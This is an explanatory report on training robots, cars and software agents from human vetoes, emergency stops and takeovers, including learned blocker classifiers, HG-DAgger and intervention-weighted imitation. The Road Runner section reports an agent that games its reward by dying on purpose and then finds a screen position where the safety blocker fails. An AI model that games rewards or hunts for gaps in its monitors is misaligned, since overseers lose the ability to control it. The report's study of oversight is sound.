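# Human interventions and takeovers as training signals for safe behavior

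## What an intervention tells a learning agent

Learning from interventions is a family of methods for training robots, self-driving cars and other automated systems under human supervision. A person watches the system act and steps in when it does something dangerous or useless. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) compares this to road testing, where a safety driver takes control when the car looks likely to perform badly, and to driving lessons, where a licensed driver watches over a beginner. In both cases the first purpose is to prevent harm, but a training algorithm can also learn which behavior is acceptable from when the person steps in and when they don't.

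Papers call the learning system a novice, a learner or a robot, and the person an expert, an operator or an overseer. This report uses *agent* for the system and *supervisor* for the person.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of the work describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which models a situation that changes in time steps. At each step the situation is in some *state* (for a car, its position, speed and heading, and the traffic around it) and the agent picks an *action*, such as a steering angle. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and sometimes on chance. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each action.

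In reinforcement learning a number, the *reward*, follows each action, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. The more useful quantity for choosing what to do is the Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

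Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Temporal-difference learning estimates these values without waiting for a run to end. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. If the next step has a value of 10, no reward comes in between and γ is 0.9, the earlier estimate moves toward 9, and the one before it toward 8.1. A penalty for a crash therefore spreads backward, step by step, to the actions that led up to it. Sutton's original paper on the method traces the idea to Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which corrected its evaluation of one position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. Some algorithms, called *off-policy*, can make these updates from actions that another policy chose, so they can learn from a human's driving as well as from the agent's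 own.

### Why trial and error and copying both fall short

A reinforcement learner finds out which actions are bad by trying them, which is acceptable for driving too slowly but not for hitting a pedestrian. Saunders and colleagues call an action *catastrophic* if the supervisor finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. An agent that learns its values directly from experience, without a model that predicts the results of its actions, has no reason to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the bad reward.

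A few catastrophes may not be enough to teach an agent to stop causing them. Saunders and colleagues declared certain outcomes in three Atari games catastrophic (in Pong, letting the paddle go close to the bottom of the screen) and trained agents that received a large penalty for these outcomes but were not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded anything an agent could earn in an episode. The agents learned to avoid the catastrophes most of the time, but the rate did not appear to be heading to zero in any of the games. In Pong the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting: the neural network lost what it had learned about the penalty once it stopped receiving it, and had to cause the catastrophe again to relearn. These are toy games and algorithms from 2017, so the persistent rate of catastrophes may not carry over to other systems, but the argument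 about the first catastrophe does not depend on the experiment.

Imitation learning starts instead from recordings of a person doing the task well. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Its weakness is that the recordings contain only states the expert reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound as a result. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, one would expect about Tε mistakes over a run of T steps, but the worst case is T²ε. Each step brings a chance ε of a mistake, which may take the agent into a state absent from the recordings, where it can go on making mistakes for the rest of the run. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the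 expected number of mistakes could be as high as 10 rather than 0.1. The gap between the states in the training data and those the agent later meets is called *distribution shift*.

The classic answer, from the same paper, is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action. The algorithm adds these labeled states to the data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavioral cloning with an interactive loop, in which the expert keeps telling the learner whether its action was right and, if not, what it should have done.

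After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies does worse than the expert by at most about u × T × ε. Here T is the length of the run, ε is now an error rate on states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the total result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a car drifts in its lane, u is a small constant and the gap grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can grow as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears.

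DAgger, though, requires a person to label every state the learner visits, which *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes as impractical in many applications. It is also awkward for a driver, because something like a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the expert's action or the agent's takes effect, so the car may not respond when the person turns the wheel. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people perceive this as lag in the controls and start to overcorrect, which degrades the labels DAgger needs. Meanwhile, a half-trained policy is partly or wholly in control of the vehicle. Letting the person act only when something is going wrong addresses much of this.

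### Vetoes, emergency stops and takeovers

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor overrides the agent. The name covers acts that leave very different records behind.

A *veto* blocks an action the agent proposes and substitutes a safe one. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the supervisor saw the current frame and the agent's proposed move, and either let the move through or replaced it with a safe one. The agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward for each blocked move. A veto is an unusually precise signal because it applies to one identifiable action, but the environment must be slow enough for a person to judge every proposal. Saunders and colleagues therefore slowed the games down, then trained a classifier, called a *blocker*, to replace the human supervisor. In robotics, the supervisor usually can't see the proposed action. Korkmaz and Bıyık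 (2025) note in *MILE* that it is difficult and slow for a robot to convey an action without taking it, so the supervisor has to decide based on what they expect the robot to do next.

An *emergency stop* ends the run. The agent can learn from it that its behavior should not continue, but not what it should have done instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study emergency stops in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* because they are the simplest form of human supervision to deploy, since the person needs a button but no skill at the task. Stops suit simulators better than roads because nobody can instantly halt and reset a car in traffic.

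In a *takeover*, the supervisor controls the system for a stretch of time and then hands it back. On the test car that Kelly and colleagues used, the human driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. In between, only the driver controlled the car. The supervisor's actions during a takeover are the *correction*, and the rule that decides at each step who is in control is the *gate*. In DAgger a coin toss decides, and in a takeover the person does. Some methods compute the gate instead, for example from how unfamiliar or risky a situation looks. But *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that current systems generally leave the operator to monitor the system, choose when to intervene and supply the correction.

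One formula describes what reaches the controls:

executed action = I × human action + (1 − I) × agent action

The indicator I is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, so the executed action is always one of the two, never a blend. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) writes the rule this way for driving, and Kelly and colleagues use the same rule with different letters. A veto sets I to 1 for a single step, and a takeover sets it to 1 for many steps in a row. The formula does not cover an emergency stop, because there is no human action to execute.

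Researchers disagree, mostly implicitly, about what the switch I depends on. Li and colleagues make it depend on the state and the agent's proposed action, so an intervention counts against the action. Kelly and colleagues make it depend only on the state. Their supervisor steps in once the car has left the situations they consider safe, so an intervention counts against the situation. Pronovost and colleagues replace the switch with a probability of intervention for each state and action, which allows for a supervisor who does not always react the same way.

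Suppose that in a certain bend the supervisor rejects three out of ten actions the agent proposes. Under this rule, three tenths of the executed actions logged there are the supervisor's, and the car may take the bend safely every time. That safety record reflects the agent and supervisor together. On its own, the agent would have taken the rejected action three times in ten, which can be seen from the indicator I but not from the car's path.

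### One takeover, step by step

An invented example helps separate the signals. A simulated car drives for ten seconds, and the system logs ten steps a second, numbered 1 to 100. At step 40 the car starts to drift toward the edge of the road. The supervisor takes the wheel at step 48 and hands it back at step 65.

| Steps | In control | I | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | agent | 0 | keeps its lane |
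| 40–47 | agent | 0 | drifts toward the edge |
| 48–64 | supervisor | 1 | returns to the lane |
| 65–100 | agent | 0 | keeps its lane |

For every step, the log holds the state, the action the agent proposed, the supervisor's action if there was one, and the state that followed. It also includes the actions the agent proposes during the takeover, which have no effect. It contains no reward. The supervisor is in control for 17 of the 100 steps, a *takeover rate* of 17%. The column on the right is only for the reader, and the log does not mark step 40 as the start of the trouble.

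The takeover at step 48 is evidence that the agent did something unacceptable beforehand. That evidence is fairly trustworthy because, as Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF*, it is often easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. But the takeover is a poor guide to which step was at fault. The drift began eight steps, or 0.8 seconds, earlier, and *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people who watch the same failure several times do not pick the same moment to step in. Li and colleagues add that the agent may already be doing the right thing by the time the supervisor acts. If the agent proposed steering back toward the lane at step 48, blaming that proposal would punish the recovery.

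The correction, steps 48 to 64, shows better behavior than the agent's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) treats it as evidence that the supervisor prefers the human action to the agent's in this state. That claim is weaker and safer than saying the human action is the best one available. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking is better than crashing, but an agent that copies it learns to brake late instead of learning to avoid the situation.

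A second complication is that the supervisor may be steering well in a position where the car should never have been, as at step 50. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method by Spencer and colleagues that therefore counts as bad all the states from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the supervisor lets go. The same step can thus be a good example for an algorithm that copies actions and a bad one for an algorithm that learns which states to seek. The start and end of a takeover can also show where a task is difficult. In work with robot arms, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task and to hand back control once it is through.

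The supervisor did nothing on the remaining 83 steps. Spencer and colleagues treat this inaction as feedback in its own right, and Korkmaz and Bıyık interpret it to mean that the agent's behavior was good enough. In their account, stepping in takes effort, so a person does it only when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect from the agent. A clumsy but harmless stretch of driving therefore draws no intervention. A supervisor who has looked away also leaves the same record as one who approves. Inaction is thus the most plentiful signal in the log but the weakest per step. In this example, labeling all 83 steps as acceptable is right for 75 of them and wrong for the eight that make up the drift, steps 40 to 47.

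## Classifiers that imitate a supervisor's vetoes

Each veto applies to one proposed action, so a set of vetoes can train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a state and a proposed action, whether the supervisor would block the action. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues built a complete training scheme around such a classifier, the blocker. Their results on three Atari games were mixed, and later researchers have worked on weaknesses that the 2017 team reported.

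### How the 2017 scheme works

The scheme has three phases. In the first, play is slowed down so that a person can veto an untrained agent's catastrophic moves, and the agent receives a penalty for each veto. The system stores every pair of state and proposed action, labeled as blocked or not blocked. Two of the researchers supervised for about 4.5 hours.

In the second phase, the researchers pause the game and train the blocker, a small neural network, on the stored pairs. The blocker takes in the game screen and the proposed action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the case resembles those the supervisor vetoed. If the number exceeds a threshold, the blocker stops the action. Letting a catastrophe through (a false negative) is much worse than stopping a harmless move (a false positive), so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which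 stops many harmless moves, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

In the third phase the supervisor leaves, and the blocker oversees the agent at normal game speed. This phase lasted 12 to 24 hours in the experiments, but the blocker is designed to stay on indefinitely in case the agent explores at random or forgets what it has learned.

The blocker also needs a replacement for each action it stops. Ideally it would learn replacements from the supervisor's own substitutions, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, with a penalty for each rejected choice, and the blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous so the agent could never run out of moves.

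The penalty is necessary because the agent never experiences the consequences of a blocked action. After a veto, the game continues from the safe action, so an agent that collected the normal reward would have no reason to stop proposing the bad one. Deciding which state or action to penalize is harder than it looks, but this scheme penalizes the action the supervisor vetoed.

Saunders and colleagues considered only *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which a change of course just before the event can still prevent. Entering a forbidden zone at the bottom of the Pong screen is one, since the paddle can always move up at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong often isn't, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The restriction makes the supervisor's job easy, since they only have to recognize an imminent catastrophe and know one action that averts it, and they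 need no skill at the game. It also keeps the labels clean, since the action to veto is the last one before the event. The researchers note that driving involves both kinds of catastrophe, and they expected their scheme to be more useful for the locally avoidable kind.

### Three Atari games

| Game | Outcome the researchers declared catastrophic | Result with the blocker in charge |
|---|---|---|
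| Pong | the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | the agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

An agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so reaching zero in Pong and Space Invaders was a large improvement. The blocked agents also improved faster and scored better than agents that received only penalties, even though constant blocking changes how the game responds to the agent and could have made learning harder.

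Saunders and colleagues also tested the Pong blocker on agents it had never overseen: agents with different architectures and a different learning algorithm, and one that they had first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and all of the agents still mastered the game. The result is encouraging, but Pong is close to the easiest possible case, because the paddle's position and the direction of its next move determine whether an action is catastrophic.

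In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. During the first phase, after the supervisor had vetoed its shots at the left barrier, it stayed further left, where it had learned that it would not be penalized. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the supervisor had almost nothing to veto there. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours of labeling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the center or on the right.

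### Why the blocker cannot retire

The penalized but unblocked agents never became safe. The researchers' evidence that catastrophic forgetting was the cause is a small experiment on the Pong agent. The blocker was still guarding this agent, so they could count how often it attempted a catastrophe without any taking place. The agent might have attempted catastrophes by chance, since it sampled its actions from a set of probabilities, or it might have overwritten what it knew about the penalty, since it was still learning. The researchers switched off the random sampling and the learning in turn.

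| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| random draw | on | 0.012 (0.004) |
| always the most probable action | on | 0.079 (0.017) |
| random draw | off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| always the most probable action | off | 0 (0) |

While learning continued, the rate of attempted catastrophic actions was higher without the randomness. Turning off learning cut the rate to a quarter or to zero. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that averages 0.012 attempts per episode makes one roughly every 83 episodes, so it can look safe while the blocker is in place, but its attempts would no longer be stopped if the blocker were removed.

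*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) presents a method for training an agent to act safely without an intervention mechanism. During training, the mechanism overrides actions based on how much worse they are than the alternatives, and the agent is penalized for them. The method has safety guarantees for both training and deployment. In experiments, the agent violated few if any constraints during training and then performed well without interventions. However, the rule for intervening uses estimated values instead of a person's vetoes, so the paper does not show that an agent can learn a supervisor's judgment in this way.

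### How an agent found the gap in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and loses a life if it catches him. Learning agents tend to learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment sends them back to repeat part of Level 1, where they can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. A blocker that stops every death on Level 1 would make this strategy impossible.

The first version of the Road Runner blocker seemed to work at first. Deaths were rare early in training, and the blocker stopped the usual form of the trick. But after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The researchers presumed that the blocker failed to recognize the danger because that position looks different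 from others in the game.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which suggests that a supervisor's occasional mistakes while labeling live play matter a great deal. But the lower rate still adds up to about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames, far from the goal of learning without a single catastrophe.

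This is distribution shift. The blocker learned from a beginner's play, and any agent that improves will reach situations the beginner never saw. In Road Runner the agent also had an incentive to find situations where the blocker was wrong, because dying there earned points. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that cause a classifier to fail. One remedy they propose is to have the supervisor do more rounds of labeling as the agent's behavior changes.

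### What a miss rate means in practice

A blocker's *recall* is the share of dangerous actions that it stops, and its *precision* is the share of stopped actions that were dangerous. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) measured both for blockers trained on different amounts of supervised play in Island Navigation, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water.

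They compared training data from two agents. One was an ordinary learning agent, as in the 2017 scheme. The other was a model-based agent, which learned to predict how the grid world responds to each action, then tried many random sequences of moves in that model and took the first move of the best one. A person blocked the unsafe moves of both.

| Supervised steps | Model-based agent: accuracy / precision / recall | Ordinary agent: accuracy / precision / recall |
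|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% / 69.4% / 100% | 57% / 53% / 98% |
| 750 | 85% / 80% / 92% | 55% / 52% / 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% / 81% / 100% | 78% / 70% / 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 86% / 78% / 100% |

Prakash and colleagues stress recall, which is 100% when the blocker misses no dangerous actions. But recall doesn't account for the harmless actions a blocker stops. Judging by the figures, about half of the actions in the test set were dangerous, so a blocker that stopped everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The ordinary agent's blocker came close to this after 750 steps, since it must have stopped nearly nine out of ten harmless actions. The advantage of the model-based data is mostly in precision, and the researchers think this is because the model-based agent explored more randomly, which exposed the blocker to a better range of situations.

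The test scores also predicted safety in use poorly. Prakash and colleagues put blockers trained on 1,000 steps in charge of agents that continued to learn. On Island Navigation, their own agent caused 100 catastrophes without a blocker and 22 with one, although the blocker trained on model-based data had missed no dangerous actions in the test. For a conventional agent, the count fell only from 188 to 157. The researchers acknowledge that a blocker is especially likely to fail in states the agent has never encountered, the same problem as in Road Runner but in a much simpler environment.

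The threshold itself can rest on firmer ground than trial and error. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, start with a person who watches a robot and stops each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. These are emergency stops and not vetoes, and the classifier judges states and not actions, but the threshold problem is the same. Suppose there are N stopped runs and the designer will accept missing a share ε of future failures. The method works as follows:

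1. For each of the N states in which the person stopped a run, compute the distance to the nearest of the other N − 1.
2. Sort these N distances and take the k-th smallest as the threshold r, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. Raise an alarm whenever the robot comes within r of any recorded stop.

If the next failure comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its distance to them is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it lies within r with probability at least 1 − ε. With 25 stopped runs and ε = 0.2, k is 21. A refined version also uses the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms. In one test, a simulated quadcopter crashed into obstacles in 52% of its runs without the warning system and in none of 50 test flights with it.

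The formula requires ε to be at least 1/(N + 1), so with 25 recorded failures, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is about 4%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a thousand would take 999 recorded failures, and hardly anyone will have that many for the rare catastrophes that blockers are meant to prevent. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible data sets, so the miss rate of any particular system may be somewhat higher or lower.

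### Dangers that build up over many steps

A blocker that judges one action at a time cannot help once a catastrophe has become unavoidable. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied both cases where blocking the next action can prevent a catastrophe and cases where it is already too late. In their first experiments, an agent had to cross a small grid without stepping on a lava square. They trained a blocker on catastrophes from a simulator, without a person, and tested it on grids the agent had not seen. The blocker reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent also solved fewer new grids than an agent without a blocker, possibly because the blocker was too cautious.

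Kenton and colleagues then moved to CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava. Once in mid-air, the agent can no longer avoid landing in the lava, so the fatal decision comes several steps before the catastrophe. Here they averaged several agents instead of using a blocker. Averaging had also helped on the grids, but it made no significant difference in CoinRun, and they suspect the delay between decision and catastrophe is the reason. Disagreement among the agents' value estimates was still a useful warning sign that could prompt a call for help, but it predicted a catastrophe much better one step ahead than ten steps ahead.

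*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the blocker to predicted future steps. The agent learns a model of its environment and, before each action, uses the model to simulate several steps of its current policy. A group of blockers rates the danger of each simulated step. If the danger exceeds a threshold at any step, a planner takes over and looks for a safe action. The supervisor only has to label the catastrophe itself, such as touching an obstacle, and the agent uses its model to identify earlier actions that lead to it. Labeling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot.

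The clearest comparison uses two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one, the puck can brake from full speed in a single step, while in the other, its acceleration is so low that braking takes about a dozen. A version of the 2017 scheme with the same blocker and planner but no look-ahead worked in the first version but failed to prevent catastrophes in the second. With look-ahead, catastrophes were close to zero in both. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for entering dangerous areas, the agent failed to reach the best policy.

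The accuracy of the model limits foresight, and the simulation must run long enough to cover the whole approach to the danger. Xu and colleagues list the second requirement as a limitation, because someone has to know the task well enough to choose the simulation's length. They also found that the blocker was sensitive to its settings.

### Blockers that face a changing agent

The clearest measurement of how a learned guard loses accuracy comes from quadcopter experiments by Feldman and colleagues, who varied how often the aircraft started in each half of a room, and so how often it hit each set of pillars. When the recorded failures included at least some collisions in both halves, even in unequal numbers, the miss rate stayed near the promised 5% however the test flights were divided between the halves. When the failures included none from one half, the miss rate rose steeply as the share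 of test flights there grew.

They then used the flagged region to change the agent, as a blocker's training signal normally would be used. The unmodified policy crashed in 52% of its runs. Telling the planner never to enter the region lowered this only to 32%, because the crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles, just outside the region. This was predictable, since a policy that obeys such a rule can only fail where the classifier is wrong. A different design left the original policy alone until an alarm went off, then steered the aircraft back toward a previously recorded safe flight. It crashed in 14% of runs. The alarm remains reliable because, until it sounds, the policy behaves exactly as it did when the person was judging it.

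Retraining is the other obvious response, and it fits naturally with takeovers. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, trained a failure classifier for robot arms on the states just before a person intervened, so the robot didn't have to complete a failure for the classifier to learn from it. Like Xu and colleagues, they used a learned model to simulate the next ten steps. A separate check looked for states far from anything in the human demonstrations. A check like this might have caught the Road Runner agent in its corner. If either check raised an alarm, the system called a person, who decided whether to step in. After each round of deployment, the researchers retrained everything on all the data collected so far.

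By the third round, robot and person together succeeded in 83% to 100% of attempts on four tasks, against 58% to 88% for an earlier method that also requests help. The failures the classifier detected overlapped by only 21% to 32% with those a person had labeled, though the best competing method reached 20%. Liu and colleagues got good results from this fairly rough detector, probably because a person was there to handle every alarm.

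A *safety filter* automatically changes a system's intended actions for safety. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters still switch abruptly between the agent's action and a safe one. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that such overrides can push a robot away from the situations covered by the demonstrations it learned from, and addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations.

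### From blocking to asking

Researchers have since applied the idea of predicting a supervisor's objections to software agents that browse the web for people. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. They then trained language models on these recordings to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. The trained models predicted interventions 61% to 63% better than the same models without this training. When the model predicts an intervention, the agent stops and asks the user what to do.

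The labels mean something different from those in the Atari experiments, though. A web user may step in because the agent is about to make a mistake that can't be undone, or because the shoes it picked cost too much. A classifier trained on both learns what these users tend to object to, which includes more than danger. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) deliberately models such preferences. Its system predicts whether a particular user would allow an agent's request for personal data, based on that user's earlier decisions and on those of people who decide similarly.

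Other recent monitors are trained without live interventions. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor for coding agents on labels assigned after the outcome of the task is known, and the monitor interrupts only when that is likely to help the agent finish. *ReAP* (2026) learns from successful and failed runs of a robot and rates each short sequence of actions before the robot carries it out. On three real tasks its balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rates on failures and on successes, was 0.804. Labeling in hindsight takes less of the supervisor's attention, but failures have to happen first. That is acceptable when a robot drops a cube or a program fails its tests, but not when the aim is to prevent the catastrophes Saunders and colleagues had in mind.

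*RoboMonitor* (2026) still missed some failures, detecting 11 of 12 in simulation and 15 of 18 on a real robot, but it triggered no false recoveries. The 2017 scheme had the opposite balance, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. *RoboMonitor*'s balance may well be right for a packing line, where an unnecessary stop wastes time and a missed failure spoils one package.

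## Imitating the corrections made during takeovers

A blocker learns which actions to stop, but a takeover also shows what to do instead. While the supervisor is in control, the log records each state and the action a competent person chose there, and an agent can learn from these pairs by ordinary behavioral cloning. Because the agent's own actions led to these states, they include the near-accidents that recordings of good driving lack.

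### Human-gated DAgger

Kelly and colleagues developed the standard version of this idea in 2018. Their algorithm, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), keeps DAgger's loop but lets the supervisor decide who is in control:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording by behavioral cloning.
2. The policy acts while the supervisor watches.
3. When the supervisor judges that the agent has entered an unsafe region, they take over, bring the system back to safety and return control.
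4. The algorithm records the supervisor's actions during takeovers, and nothing else, and adds them to the training data.
5. It trains a new policy on all the data collected so far and returns to step 2.

The cloned policy in step 1 is necessary because an untrained policy would take the car to places it will never visit once it can drive, and corrections there would help little.

A driver with uninterrupted control doesn't perceive the lag that comes with DAgger's random switching of control, so their labels are closer to how they normally steer. The lag makes drivers overcorrect, which Kelly and colleagues compare to the way a pilot's repeated corrections can make an aircraft oscillate. They add that some patterns of switching between two controllers can cause instability even when each controller is stable on its own.

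Changing the coin's odds doesn't clearly solve this. Favoring the human gives good labels but few of the states the agent would reach alone, while favoring the agent gives more of those states but worse labels. In the experiments, the human's chance of being in control started at 0.85 and shrank by a factor of 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round the driver's action took effect less than half the time. DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels had deteriorated, although they did not measure this directly.

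HG-DAgger depends on a supervisor who recognizes danger and reacts in time. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't do that.

### A doubt threshold learned from takeovers

Takeovers also show where the supervisor stops trusting the agent, and HG-DAgger uses this to estimate where the finished policy will be unsafe. The policy is an *ensemble*, several neural networks that learn the same task. They tend to agree in situations that the training data cover well and to disagree elsewhere. For each observation, the algorithm calculates how much the networks' steering commands vary and how much their speed commands vary, and combines the two variances, v₁ and v₂, into a single number, the *doubt*:

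doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

Each time the supervisor takes over, the system logs the doubt at that moment. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of this log, so with 40 takeovers it is the average of the final ten. Kelly and colleagues leave out earlier takeovers because they were responses to cruder policies than the final one.

To test the doubt threshold, they had a simulated car weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, starting from states above and below the threshold. Both groups of states came from the same range of positions, headings and speeds, so that the high-doubt group would not consist of states the car could not recover from. The car collided 0.6 times per kilometer when it started below the threshold and 7.5 times when it started above, about 12 times as often. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometer when it started below and 12.1 times when it started above,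 about 20 times as often.

The threshold therefore separates better from worse situations, but one collision every 1.6 kilometers is still far from safe driving. Doubt also measures unfamiliarity, not danger. Unfamiliar places will be the dangerous ones if drivers avoid risky places and so leave them out of the data, as Kelly and colleagues assume. But doubt will be low whenever the networks all output the same wrong action. The researchers used the threshold only to evaluate the finished policy, and proposed that a future system could use it to trigger a switch to a more cautious controller.

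### The driving experiments

Behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labeled steps of human driving. Each method then received five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. The last HG-DAgger round had fewer, because by then the agent avoided trouble so well that the driver rarely had to step in. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, measured by both collisions and road departures.

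Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with obstacles that existed only in software. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, while DAgger had one of each and behavioral cloning had one collision and six departures. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer than DAgger's to that of the human drivers, by a measure of how much two distributions overlap.

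These counts come from five obstacle layouts and the first 5,000 samples for each method. Dividing the counts by the reported rates per meter gives only about one kilometer of driving each for DAgger and behavioral cloning. A policy that averaged one collision per kilometer would still have more than a one-in-three chance of driving a kilometer without a collision. Kelly and colleagues say that the test-car results have limited statistical significance and mainly suggest that the method deserves more real-world testing.

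### Reweighting the data instead of discarding it

HG-DAgger trains on 17 steps of the 100-step example, the correction in steps 48 to 64. It logs the doubt at step 48 and discards the rest, including the good lane keeping and the drift. The new policy learns to steer back from the edge of the road, but its training data doesn't identify the drift as a mistake.

Discarding the agent's own steps seems prudent, since some of them are mistakes. However, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* argues that it can backfire. Without those steps, retraining can change the policy a great deal, and the changed policy may then make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. The paper's method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the agent's steps in the training data but draws half of each training batch from the corrections and half from everything else.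 The policy π minimizes the sum of two errors:

|π(s_I) − a_I|² + |π(s_R) − a_R|²

Here s_I and a_I are a state and the human action from a correction, and s_R and a_R are a state and action from the rest of the data. Corrections are usually the smaller group, so each corrected step counts for more. In the example, it counts almost five times as much as a step the agent drove.

The paper derives this from reinforcement learning. It treats the collected data as a distribution q over runs, which the supervisor shapes by intervening, and assumes that they try to maximize

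(expected logarithm of the return) − KL(q ‖ p)

The return is the discounted reward of a run, p is the distribution of runs that the current policy would produce, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. Training the next policy on q then raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return. HG-DAgger in effect assumes that q consists only of corrections, which ignores the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The researchers chose the half-and-half split because it worked well across their data sets without tuning, and the derivation does not explain it.

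The researchers tested IWR in simulation because the pandemic kept them away from their robot arms. In one task the arm had to thread a rod through a ring, and in the other it had to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Training began with 30 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of takeovers. When takeovers were compared with full demonstrations, the human provided the same number of steps in both conditions.

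| Training method | Threading, success rate | Coffee machine, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The coffee figures are averages over three operators, and the threading data came from one operator. Each figure is the best result from any point in training, which overstates the performance of all the methods. Training on all the data without the half-and-half split reached only 74.7% on threading, so the weighting matters. The way the algorithm uses the data also matters, since IWR trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger still reached 87.3% on threading, against 75.3% for HG-DAgger.

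IWR treats all the agent's steps alike, including those just before a takeover, which are the most likely to be mistakes. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, address this with a system called Sirius. It sorts the data into four classes and sets a target share of the training for each:

- Corrections make up 50%.
- The 15 steps before each takeover get 0%.
- The original demonstrations keep the share they have in the data.
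- The agent's other steps make up the rest.

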